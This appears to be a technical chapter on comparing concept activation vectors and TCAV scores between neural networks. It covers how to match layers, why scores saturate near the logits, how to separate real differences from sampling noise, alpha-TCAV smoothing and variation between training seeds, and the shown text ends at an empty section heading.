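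The analyst should set the thresholds before computing any scores, and report the accuracies alongside the scores, since 91% and 89% are practically the same result. The list of concepts should also be short enough for people to use. In a test with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when checking 8 concepts, but only 57% when checking 32.

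Sometimes a concept passes the test in only one network. Suppose held-out accuracy for stripes is 94% in network A and 61% in network B. The analyst should report both accuracies, give A's score, and mark B's score as "not measured". Entering 0 would be wrong, because a poor vector can give a score near zero whether or not the output depends on stripes. Network B may encode stripes in a different layer or in a form that no linear classifier can read. Huang and Chang's counting network shows that even weakly readable information can change an answer.

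The difference in recoverability shows only what a linear classifier can detect at those layers. To compare how much the outputs depend on stripes, the analyst can change the stripes in the input and measure the effect in both networks, which requires no vector. If B's output changes, B depends on stripes in a way the vector did not capture. If it hardly changes over many suitable edits, that is evidence that B depends little on stripes.

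Comparisons of whole profiles should use only the concepts that pass in every network, and should come with a list of which concepts failed and where. Otherwise, comparing an average over 20 concepts in network A with an average over 12 in network B would mix different sets of concepts. However, removing concepts that only one network encodes clearly can make the networks look more alike than they are.

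## Matching layers between networks of different depth

An analyst who compares concept vectors between two networks must choose which layer of one to compare with which layer of the other. Researchers often pick a single layer in each. For example, *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* uses the second, middle layer of its small vision transformer, on the grounds that middle layers of transformers hold high-level features. The choice of layer can affect the comparison, since even adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores for a concept, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026).

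### Why the score changes with the layer

A concept may be hard to read at some layers. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise colours accurately throughout a network, while their accuracy for objects increased in the higher layers. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), accuracy rose with depth for snakes but was highest in the intermediate layers for "high-low frequency" (fine texture next to coarse texture).

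TCAV scores also differ between layers where the concept is equally readable. Nicolson and colleagues tested stripes in a ResNet50 and got concept vectors with more than 96% accuracy at every layer they examined. The scores did not indicate that stripes affect the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in the earlier layers, but indicated a positive influence near the end of the network.

The gap effect shows where such differences come from. Let d₁ and d₂ be the concept gaps at an earlier and a later layer, and g₁ and g₂ the gradients of the zebra logit at those layers for one photograph. By the chain rule,

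g₁ · d₁ = g₂ · (J d₁),

where J is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones, for that photograph. If the part of the network between the two layers is *affine*, meaning that it only takes weighted sums and adds constants, then J is the same for every input and J d₁ = d₂. The gap effect is then identical at both layers. Any difference between layers must therefore come from the nonlinear steps between them, such as ReLU.

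A single ReLU can produce a large difference. In an invented example, the zebra logit is twice the output of one neuron, whose input is 3 for every striped probe photograph and −5 for every plain one. After the ReLU, the values are 3 and 0, so the gap shrinks from 8 to 3.

| Zebra photograph | Neuron's input | Gap effect before the ReLU | Gap effect after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 16 | 6 |
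| G | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| **Mean** | | 8 | 6 |
| **TCAV score** | | 0.5 | 1 |

In photograph G the neuron is off, so a small change in its input has no effect, while a small change in its output still raises the logit. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things about the same network. Someone who took the first column from one copy of the network and the second from another would report a difference between two identical networks.

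The vectors may also represent different aspects of the concept at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that matched the vector for "car" as strongly as possible at successive layers. The images showed box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars at later ones. This is only an impression from pictures, but it is consistent with the gradual improvement in accuracy for objects.

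### Can two layers share a concept vector?

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether vectors at two layers could ever be equivalent. They call a vector u at the earlier layer and a vector v at the later one *consistent* if adding either has the same result for every input:

f(a + u) = f(a) + v for every activation a,

where f is now the part of the network between the two layers. Since v is constant, differentiating both sides gives f′(a + u) = f′(a). The slope of f must therefore repeat whenever the activation moves by u. It follows that f is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats with period u.

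ReLU fails this condition. If u adds 3 to a neuron's input, the output rises by 3 when the input was 2, by 1 when it was −2, and not at all when it was −5, so no single v fits all three. Nicolson and colleagues show that the sigmoid, another common activation function, fails it for every u except zero.

The condition allows f to curve by any amount in directions other than u, provided that it is linear along u, because a function that doesn't vary along u also counts as repeating. A ReLU neuron that stays positive for all realistic inputs is linear in practice. But exact consistency is impossible if u switches on even one neuron for some inputs and not for others, which is likely in a network with many neurons.

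Nicolson and colleagues moved the activations at two layers along each layer's stripes vector, by about 1% of the activations' average length, and measured the distance between the results at the later layer. This error remained above zero even when the later layer's vector was optimised to minimise it. The error was larger with the ordinary stripes vector, and larger still with vectors computed from random images. The stripes vectors of the two layers are therefore related but not interchangeable. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) applied the same measure to a vision transformer, where the error peaked at layers 5 and 6 and then fell towards its minimum.

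Inconsistent vectors can still produce the same TCAV score, because the score only counts signs for one class. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how well the scores agree across layers. Let p be the share of layers whose TCAV score is higher than the average score of random vectors. Their *layer consistency score* is |2p − 1|, which is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. The measure is meant to include only statistically significant scores.

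The mean was 0.841 for a small network trained on Elements, their dataset of artificial coloured shapes, and 0.868 for the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, so on average 92% and 93% of the layers, respectively, were on the majority side. If the side at each of eight layers were decided by an independent coin toss, the mean would be 0.27, so the layers agree far more than they would by chance.

Some combinations of class and concept scored well below average. For Elements, 23% of the 690 combinations scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. For ImageNet, 14% of the 96 combinations did. The layers were evenly split in 5.5% of combinations for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet. In one such conflict, the shape "cross" appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next, although classifiers recognised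 shapes with over 93% accuracy at both layers.

Their melanoma classifier gave a similar contradiction for rulers. Judging by the TCAV score, rulers appeared to have a positive influence on the malignant class at layer3.4 and a negative one at layer4.2, and the accuracies of the vectors differed by less than one percentage point. However, layer4.2 is the last block of a ResNet50, where TCAV scores are unsuitable for this kind of comparison.

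### Scores just before the logits

As the discussion of sign counts mentioned, scores saturate when only weighted sums remain between the layer and the logits. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, state this as a theorem. Suppose the logit is an affine function of the activation,

h(a) = w · a + b.

A step of size ε along the concept vector v changes the logit by h(a + εv) − h(a) = ε(w · v). Dividing by ε gives a sensitivity of w · v, which is the same for every activation, so a single concept vector gives a TCAV score of exactly 1 or 0.

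Averaging over positions is affine too, so the theorem also covers the output of the last block in ResNet50 and Inception-v3. Nicolson and colleagues had described the effect in 2024 and excluded such layers from their tests on Elements and ImageNet, but not from the melanoma example. The theorem applies to logits. If the analyst differentiates a log probability instead, the sensitivity depends on the input, but with only two classes its sign is the same for every input.

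Published scores at these layers often lie between 0 and 1 because researchers average over many vectors, each fitted with different examples. Aslam and colleagues tested a network that separates blond from other hair, using "necktie" as the concept and 30 refitted vectors per layer. With classifier normals, the score at Inception-v3's last block averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 would give.

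The average TCAV score over refitted concept vectors measures how certain the sign of the sensitivity is, not how large the sensitivity is. If the sensitivities are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above zero depends only on μ/σ. Suppose network A has μ = 2 and σ = 2, and network B has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05. The average score is then 0.84 for A and almost 1 for B, although B's mean sensitivity is a tenth of A's. Fitting each vector to more probe images also moves the average towards 0 or 1, because the refitted vectors then vary less.

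TCAV scores of exactly 0 or 1 are common. In the melanoma audit by Rahman and colleagues, they made up 95.8% of the TCAV scores from the Captum software.

The gap effect does keep the strength at this layer. Since the logit is affine here, w · d equals the average logit of the probe images with the concept minus the average logit of those without it. The zebra photographs don't affect this number, and the analyst could compute it from the network's outputs alone, which makes it easy to compare between networks of any depth. But it is only a difference in output between two groups of photographs, so it relies entirely on well-matched negatives.

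### The last layer as a substitute for earlier ones

Aslam and colleagues propose using the *penultimate layer*, the one just before the logits, in place of the last few layers before it. This cut running time by 13% to 32% in their tests. It would also remove much of the problem of matching layers between networks of different depth, provided that the earlier layers give the same result as the penultimate layer.

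To check this, they define an *agreement score*. At a threshold t, two layers agree on a concept if both TCAV scores exceed t or neither does. The layers disagree only when t lies between the two scores, T₁ and T₂, so the share of thresholds at which they agree is 1 − |T₁ − T₂|. The agreement score is the average of this share over all concepts.

The table gives the agreement with the penultimate layer when the concept vector is a difference of means. It lists each network's layers backwards from the output. CelebA refers to classifiers of hair colour and gender, ISIC to melanoma classifiers, and SCDB to classifiers of artificial shapes. The ImageNet column covers only the concept of stripes, for animal classes such as zebra and lion.

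| Network and layer | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Mixed_7c | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Mixed_7b | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.843 | 0.984 |
| Mixed_7a | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| Mixed_6e | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.237 | 0.438 |
| Mixed_6d | 1.000 | 0.720 | 0.257 | 0.665 |
| ResNet50, layer4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| layer4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
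| layer4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| layer3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| layer3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |
| DenseNet121, denselayer16 | 0.200 | 0.896 | 0.935 | 0.975 |
| denselayer15 | 0.999 | 0.548 | 0.929 | 0.744 |
| denselayer14 | 0.964 | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| denselayer13 | 0.529 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.705 |
| denselayer11 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.877 | 0.992 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that the final block agrees strongly with the penultimate layer, since most values exceed 0.75. This threshold is low, because two layers with independent scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1 would differ by a third on average, giving an agreement of 0.67. Twelve of the 60 values in the table are below 0.67. The baseline also depends on how the scores are spread. If one layer gives only zeros and ones and the other is uniform, the expected agreement is 0.5, but if nearly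 every concept scores close to 1 at both layers, even mismatched concepts will agree almost perfectly. An analyst can find the baseline for a particular list of concepts by pairing each concept's score at one layer with a different concept's score at the other and measuring the agreement.

The values for Mixed_7c and layer4.2 are not evidence of agreement either. Only averaging lies between these layers and the penultimate one, so with a difference of means, each has the same gap effect as the penultimate layer and the signs must match. Two values are below 1, presumably because the random examples differed.

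DenseNet121 has the most erratic results. On CelebA, agreement is 0.200 at the layer closest to the output and 0.999 one layer further back. An agreement of 0.200 means the scores differed by 0.8 on average, so most concepts that seemed to favour a class at one layer seemed to count against it at the other.

The network's design is a likely cause. Each layer in a DenseNet block adds 32 channels to a stack, which reaches 1,024 channels by the end of the last block. A concept vector for one layer covers only that layer's 32 channels, so it misses any information about the concept in the rest of the stack. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares networks only at the outputs of whole blocks, because operations within a block don't yield stable features. The same rule would exclude all five DenseNet rows.

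Agreement between layers also depends on the kind of concept vector. In most of the table, it was lower with classifier normals than with the difference of means. In RoBERTa, a language model that Aslam and colleagues trained to detect toxic comments, classifier normals gave agreement between 0.440 and 0.697 across five layers, compared with 1.000 for the difference of means. The exception was ImageNet, where classifier normals raised ResNet50's agreement at layer4.1 from 0.662 to 0.932, and Aslam and colleagues recommend them for such data. An analyst who followed this advice would be choosing the vector because it makes layers agree, but agreement doesn't show that the vector represents the concept.

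The penultimate layer can therefore reasonably stand in for the one or two blocks before it in ResNet50 and Inception-v3 on the simpler tasks. It doesn't represent the whole network, and the strengths may differ between layers even where the signs agree.

### One vector fused from many layers

*GCAV* builds one representation of the concept from all the layers under study. It starts with an ordinary concept vector at each layer, which a small network for that layer compresses to a fixed length. Further training moves the compressed vectors for the same concept at different layers closer together and away from vectors computed from random images. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer, then combines the concept's compressed vectors into a single global vector. Finally, a decoder for each layer converts the global vector back into that layer's coordinates, and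 the result replaces the layer's original vector in the TCAV calculation.

The method was tested on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation of the TCAV score across layers, first with the ordinary vectors and then with the fused one.

| Class: concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra: striped, ordinary | 0.783 ± 0.185 | 0.593 ± 0.073 | 0.601 ± 0.145 |
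| Zebra: striped, fused | 0.699 ± 0.042 | 0.597 ± 0.050 | 0.600 ± 0.017 |
| Zebra: zigzagged, ordinary | 0.647 ± 0.232 | 0.578 ± 0.051 | 0.618 ± 0.095 |
| Zebra: zigzagged, fused | 0.503 ± 0.027 | 0.597 ± 0.049 | 0.628 ± 0.031 |
| Zebra: dotted, ordinary | 0.463 ± 0.218 | 0.470 ± 0.063 | 0.484 ± 0.130 |
| Zebra: dotted, fused | 0.373 ± 0.019 | 0.479 ± 0.046 | 0.408 ± 0.021 |
| Spider web: cobwebbed, ordinary | 0.808 ± 0.140 | 0.644 ± 0.127 | 0.619 ± 0.169 |
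| Spider web: cobwebbed, fused | 0.840 ± 0.109 | 0.784 ± 0.083 | 0.554 ± 0.091 |

The table doesn't support the conclusion *GCAV* draws from such differences in the means, that "different architectures inherently emphasize different features". GoogLeNet's mean ordinary score for stripes is 0.19 higher than ResNet50V2's, but GoogLeNet's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.185 across layers, so the difference between the networks is about as large as the typical variation within GoogLeNet. The mean therefore depends heavily on which layers are included, though the standard deviation isn't a margin of error for it, because the layers aren't a random sample. The averages include all nine main blocks of GoogLeNet, but only blocks from the last two of ResNet50V2's four stages.

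The comparison also used only one trained network of each architecture. Rahman and colleagues found that TCAV profiles correlate poorly even between melanoma classifiers that differ only in their random seed, so a second GoogLeNet might have given a different mean. A higher mean shows that the sensitivity to stripes was positive more often, not that it was stronger. In MobileNetV2, zigzags score higher than stripes for the class zebra with both kinds of vector.

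Fusing the vectors reduces the spread in every row, but the method is trained to do that. One term of its training objective is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, and a second term keeps the fused vector close to the original ones. When the researchers removed the terms that preserve the original vectors, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly even though the scores contained no information about the concept, so low variance can't validate the method.

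The result depends largely on the weights given to the two terms. For stripes and zebra in GoogLeNet, weighting variance three times as heavily as closeness gives the published 0.699 ± 0.042. Equal weights give 0.841 ± 0.172, with a spread almost as large as that of ordinary vectors. Across the settings tried, the mean for GoogLeNet ranged from 0.510 to 0.841, varying by more than the differences between the three architectures.

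Fusion can also create or reverse differences between networks. For cobwebs, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2 differ by 0.025 with ordinary vectors and by 0.230 with fused ones. For zigzags, GoogLeNet scores higher than ResNet50V2 before fusion and lower after it.

Two other results don't follow directly from the training objective. Heat maps made with the fused vector concentrated more on the zebra's body and less on the sky. The researchers also altered the photographs of dots so that one layer of GoogLeNet processed them more like stripes. The zebra score for dots at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with the ordinary vector but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the fused one, so the fused vector was somewhat resistant to tampering at a single layer. A convincing validation would test whether the fused scores correctly rank networks known to depend on a concept to different degrees.

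### Matching by relative depth or by similarity

The usual alternative is to compare layers at the same *relative depth*, for example halfway through each network. This works best for networks of the same family. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that making a convolutional network deeper in effect inserts new layers between the old ones. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this for ResNet56 and ResNet20, in which deeper layers of one network have deeper predicted counterparts in the other.

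Language models show a similar pattern, with weaker agreement between families. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in three models and found that the similarities between concepts agreed strongly across models at matched depths in the middle third of the networks. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) also found similar concepts at comparable depths, but only limited alignment between model families. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), the correlation between models in how they arrange the same texts was 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the networks and about 0.64 at the final layer. All these results concern what the layers represent, and two models can arrange concepts in the same way but use them differently.

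Matching layers by relative depth can be badly wrong when the networks have different architectures. Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's. The upper half resembled about the next third, so the end of the ResNet corresponds to a point just under 60% of the way through the transformer. The transformer's last layers resembled no part of the ResNet. Extra depth can also go unused. In a convolutional network with eight times the usual depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one.

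An analyst could instead match layers by measured similarity. Raghu and colleagues used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. If X and Y hold the layers' activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a layer's coordinates or rescaling the whole layer doesn't change the result. Shah (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, lets each layer match several layers of the other network in different proportions, which suits networks of unequal depth.

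*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that two layers can have high CKA similarity while encoding different features. Picking the most similar layers may also make the networks' concept scores look more alike than they are.

Matching networks by their best layer for reading the concept has a different problem, because the best layer varies by concept. In a vision-language model based on Llama 3.2, *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that image concepts were usually easiest to detect 78 to 90% of the way through the network, while the best layers for text concepts were more scattered. The depth at which a concept becomes readable is still worth reporting. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) gives the relative depth of the highest accuracy and the accuracy-weighted average depth, both on a scale from 0 to 1. However,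 the average is insensitive. If accuracy rises steadily from 80% at the first layer to 100% at the last, the average is 0.52, close to the 0.50 for a concept that is equally readable at every layer.

### What to report

None of these methods finds a uniquely correct pair of layers, so a comparison shouldn't rest on one pair. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing concept vectors at several layers, and this is the best basis for comparing networks too. The analyst should choose the layers before seeing any scores and use only the outputs of complete blocks, for example those closest to 50%, 75% and 100% of each network's depth. At each layer, the report should give the gap effect and the concept's held-out accuracy. (Variance shares also depend on the layer and need the same treatment.)

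A simple check then shows whether the conclusion depends on how the layers are matched. The table gives invented values for the effect of stripes on the gap between the zebra and horse logits (zebra minus horse) in three networks.

| Relative depth | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Last block | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A has a larger gap effect than B however the analyst pairs their layers, because A's lowest value, 1.9, is higher than B's highest, 1.4. A also exceeds C at every relative depth, but A's value at 50% is lower than C's at 75%, so their order depends on the pairing. If one is a ResNet and the other a transformer, equal relative depth may be the wrong pairing, and the order of A and C is uncertain.

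In such a case the analyst should report all the values and say that the order depends on the layers. The analyst should not average the values, because that would put A ahead of C by 2.3 to 1.5 and hide this dependence. Changing the stripes in the photographs may settle the order, since it requires no choice of layer.

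## Separating a real difference from sampling noise

In the last table, network A's gap effect was larger than network B's whichever layers the analyst compared. But the values came from one set of photographs and one trained copy of each network. Other photographs or another training run would have given different values, and A's effect might not have been larger.

### Where the variation comes from

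The probe set is a sample, so a new draw gives a new concept vector. For a difference of means d, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance in *α-TCAV* as

Cov(d) = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the activations within the two groups. Suppose both groups vary equally and the analyst has 50 striped photographs and 1,000 others. The two terms are then proportional to 1/50 and 1/1,000, so the striped photographs cause 95% of the variance. Collecting more random photographs would hardly help.

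Fitting a classifier can add variation, because many solvers start at a random point and process the examples in random order. This variation seems to be small. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, by Wenkmann and Garreau, found that changing the random start of the fit made almost no difference in a test on income data. A difference of means doesn't add this variation, because it is calculated directly from the examples.

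The test inputs are a sample too. If the stripes concept raises the zebra class score for 80% of all zebra photographs, a TCAV score computed from 50 of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.06, even with a perfect concept vector.

Finally, every trained network depends on its *training seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Someone choosing between two finished networks can ignore what another seed would have produced, but someone claiming that one architecture depends on stripes more than another has to consider it.

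### The original test

Even a random set of photographs yields a concept vector. To rule out such meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random negatives, and compute a TCAV score from each one. They then use a two-sided t-test to compare the average score with 0.5, halving the significance threshold as a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

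The t-test divides the distance between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error, which shrinks as the number of refits grows. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 refits, the standard error is 0.0045, so the average is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and easily passes the test, even though a score of 0.52 means the two signs are almost equally common. The refits also share the same positive examples, so with the 50 striped photographs, the test would not capture most of the variation in the vector.

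Later versions replace the fixed value of 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of random vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, with networks that have the same architecture but randomised computations. The analyst applies the whole method to B such networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (1 + B).

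With 19 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This version guards against scores that the architecture alone would produce.

Each of these tests compares one network's score with a neutral value, so the results don't show whether two networks differ. Two networks can both pass with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, or with identical scores of 0.7. Even a pass in one network and a failure in the other isn't evidence of a difference. Suppose network A scores 0.62 and network B scores 0.58, each with a standard error of 0.05. A is 2.4 standard errors above the neutral value of 0.5 and passes at the 5% level, while B is 1.6 above and fails. Yet the difference between them is 0.04, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.07 if the errors are independent.

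An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), came closer to the right test. It subtracts one network's TCAV score for "dog" from another's and shows the same difference for random vectors. However, it averages each network's score over the layers that passed a t-test, so the two scores may come from different layers.

### Why more examples may not steady the score

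Wenkmann and Garreau analyzed how much concept vectors vary when the positive examples stay fixed and the number of random negatives, N, grows. They showed that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls as 1/N. For a difference of means, this follows because the average of the positives is constant and the variance of an average of N independent activations is 1/N times the variance of one. Sensitivity is the inner product of the vector with a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

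The TCAV score does not necessarily do the same, because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues model the measured sensitivity for one photograph as normally distributed around its true value μ, with a standard deviation of σ/√N, where N now counts all the probe examples. The measured sensitivity is then positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the probability of a positive sign for three values of μ.

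| Examples N | μ = 0 | μ = 0.01σ | μ = 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

If the true sensitivity is zero, the estimated sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many examples the analyst collects. Its variance stays at 1/4, the largest possible for any score between 0 and 1. If the true sensitivity is close to zero, the sign eventually settles, but this may take far more examples than anyone has.

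Wenkmann and Garreau call such photographs *borderline points*. Adding more zebra photographs doesn't average them out, because the same concept vector determines all their signs. If a fifth of the zebras are borderline and have similar gradients, their signs flip together, and the TCAV score jumps by 0.2 from one draw of the probe set to the next.

They tested this on several image and text models with 10 to 300 negative examples. The table gives values from the curves they fitted for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in a middle layer of ResNet50. The vectors may differ in scale, so their variances are comparable only within a row.

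| Kind of vector | Vector variance, N = 10 | Vector variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.056 |

The difference of means comes closest to the theory. With the support vector machine, the default in the original software, using thirty times as many negatives reduces the vector's variance by only slightly more than a third. Borderline points can't be the whole reason its TCAV score stays noisy, because the vector itself also stays noisy. The gap between methods was wider in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. With 300 negatives, the standard deviation of the TCAV score in one layer was 0.15 for logistic regression and 0.04 for the difference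 of means.

### Splitting the sample

Kim and colleagues introduced a way of averaging TCAV scores that Schnoor and colleagues call *Multi-TCAV*. The analyst divides N examples into s batches of n = N/s, computes a vector from each batch, and averages the s TCAV scores. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the average falls as 1/s. They recommend computing many vectors from modest batches to get a stable TCAV score, and using a single large sample to get a stable vector.

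Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In their normal model, a photograph with μ = 0.1σ has an expected score of 0.98 with one vector from 400 examples, but an expected average of only 0.69 with sixteen vectors from 25 examples each. Splitting the examples doesn't always reduce the variance either. For the same photograph, the standard deviation is 0.15 with one vector, 0.18 with four and 0.12 with sixteen. When μ = 0, by contrast, each split lowers it, from 0.50 to 0.25 to 0.13.

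The two recommendations conflict less when random photographs are plentiful, because the analyst can then add batches without shrinking them. But scores are still pulled towards 0.5, and more strongly when the activations are noisier, so two networks with the same true sensitivity can get different Multi-TCAV scores from identical batches.

### A smooth replacement for the sign count

α-TCAV replaces each sign, which counts as 0 or 1, with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but one near zero counts as about 0.5. The number α controls how steep the transition is. A very large α gives back the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near zero gives 0.5 for everything.

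Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings. Both depend on τ, the standard error of the photograph's sensitivity:

α† = 1/τ and α* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)).

With α†, the score is the probability that the true sensitivity μ is positive, given the measured sensitivity S. This follows from Bayes' theorem if all values of μ are equally plausible before the measurement. Given S, μ is then normally distributed around S with standard deviation τ, so it is positive with probability Φ(S/τ). With α*, the expected score equals that of Multi-TCAV with s batches, but the analyst computes only one vector from the whole sample. Under the normal model, the score's variance is never larger than Multi-TCAV's. For a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero, the variance is 67% of Multi-TCAV's with two batches and approaches 64% as the number of batches grows.

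The standard error is easy to compute for a difference of means. The sensitivity g · d equals the average of g · a over the activations a of the positive examples minus the same average over the negatives. Each g · a is a single number, so

τ² = (variance of g · a over the positives)/n₊ + (variance of g · a over the negatives)/n₋.

This is the textbook standard error of a difference between two averages, and it requires no covariance matrix of the layer.

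The five invented zebras from the first section had sensitivities of 2.0, 2.2, 0.4, 1.0 and −1.4. If τ were 1 for each, α† would give 0.98, 0.99, 0.66, 0.84 and 0.08, which average 0.71. With α* and five batches, the average would be 0.64. The ordinary TCAV score was 0.8.

Schnoor and colleagues tested both settings on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species, and probe sets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. They drew each probe set 250 times and used five batches for Multi-TCAV. The α* score had the lowest variance and closely followed Multi-TCAV's average, while the ordinary TCAV score varied most. α* ranked the concepts almost the same way as Multi-TCAV, and α† almost the same way as ordinary TCAV, with rank correlations close to 1 in both cases. They repeated the experiment with three network seeds but retrained only the classifier on top of a fixed ResNet18, so the results give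 little evidence about variation between fully retrained networks.

Smoothing also can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. The researchers checked the signs against two reference vectors, one computed from all the birds and one that balanced the species. The α† score was more accurate against the first, and α* against the second. For some smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly with more examples, because the vector converged to a direction that partly represented the species.

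### What happens when a layer is rescaled

Under both settings, if the concept vector is an unscaled difference of means, rescaling the neurons doesn't change the score, even when each neuron has a different scaling factor. The sensitivity and τ are both computed from the products g · a, in which the neurons' units cancel, as they do in the gap effect.

For vectors of length one, rescaling a layer changes the score unless the analyst recalculates α. If S = 0.4 and τ = 0.4, then α† = 2.5 and the score is Φ(1) = 0.84. Multiplying the whole layer by 10 reduces both S and τ to a tenth. Recalculating α† gives 25, which keeps the score at 0.84, and the α* score for five batches likewise stays at Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Keeping α at 2.5 would instead give Φ(0.1) = 0.54, even though the network computes the same function. Using the same numerical α in two networks is therefore invalid for such vectors.

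Unequal factors cause a smaller problem for vectors of length one. They change each redrawn vector's length by a different proportion, so S/τ can shift slightly under both settings. With classifier normals, they can reverse the sign of the sensitivity, as in the earlier rescaling example. In that case, no choice of α helps unless the analyst standardises the activations first.

A score that is unaffected by rescaling may still not measure strength. Suppose stripes raise the zebra log-odds by 0.2 in two networks, but the standard error is 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other. If the measured values equal the true ones, α† is 0.98 for the first and 0.69 for the second. With enough examples, both scores would approach 1, as would the score of a third network with an effect of only 0.02. α† measures how certain the effect's sign is, as does an average TCAV score over refitted vectors. To compare how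 much two networks depend on a concept, the analyst should use the gap effect and report its uncertainty separately.

### Variation between training seeds

Networks that differ only in their seed can be equally accurate and still depend on a concept to very different degrees. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and tested how closely each model's links between pronouns and occupations followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The models' accuracy on this test was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation measuring gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

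Explanations of individual decisions also vary with the training seed. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert's *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models per task with different seeds and computed each word's relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). When one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James", equally accurate models gave almost identical explanations. When the second class simply lacked "John", the average correlation between models' explanations for that class fell to around 0.7. Measuring dependence on a concept may therefore require more seeds when models rely on the concept's absence.

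Models that differ only in their random seed can even fall into different categories. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) classifies vision transformers as aligned, inverted or unexplainable, and three seeds of a single training configuration produced one of each. Rahman and colleagues also found such variation in the TCAV profiles of melanoma classifiers.

Sellam and colleagues propose the *Multi-Bootstrap* to account for variation across both seeds and test examples. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the existing data. From 25 seeds, for example, the program draws 25 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the test examples in the same way, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times.

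One study used resampling to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with swapped pronouns. One set of models saw this text only in a short extra phase of training, and the other trained on it from the start. The second set's bias correlation was lower by 0.064. Redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, redrawing only the 60 occupations gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132. An analyst who ignored the limited number of occupations would therefore have reported a difference that the data don't establish.

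### A procedure for two networks

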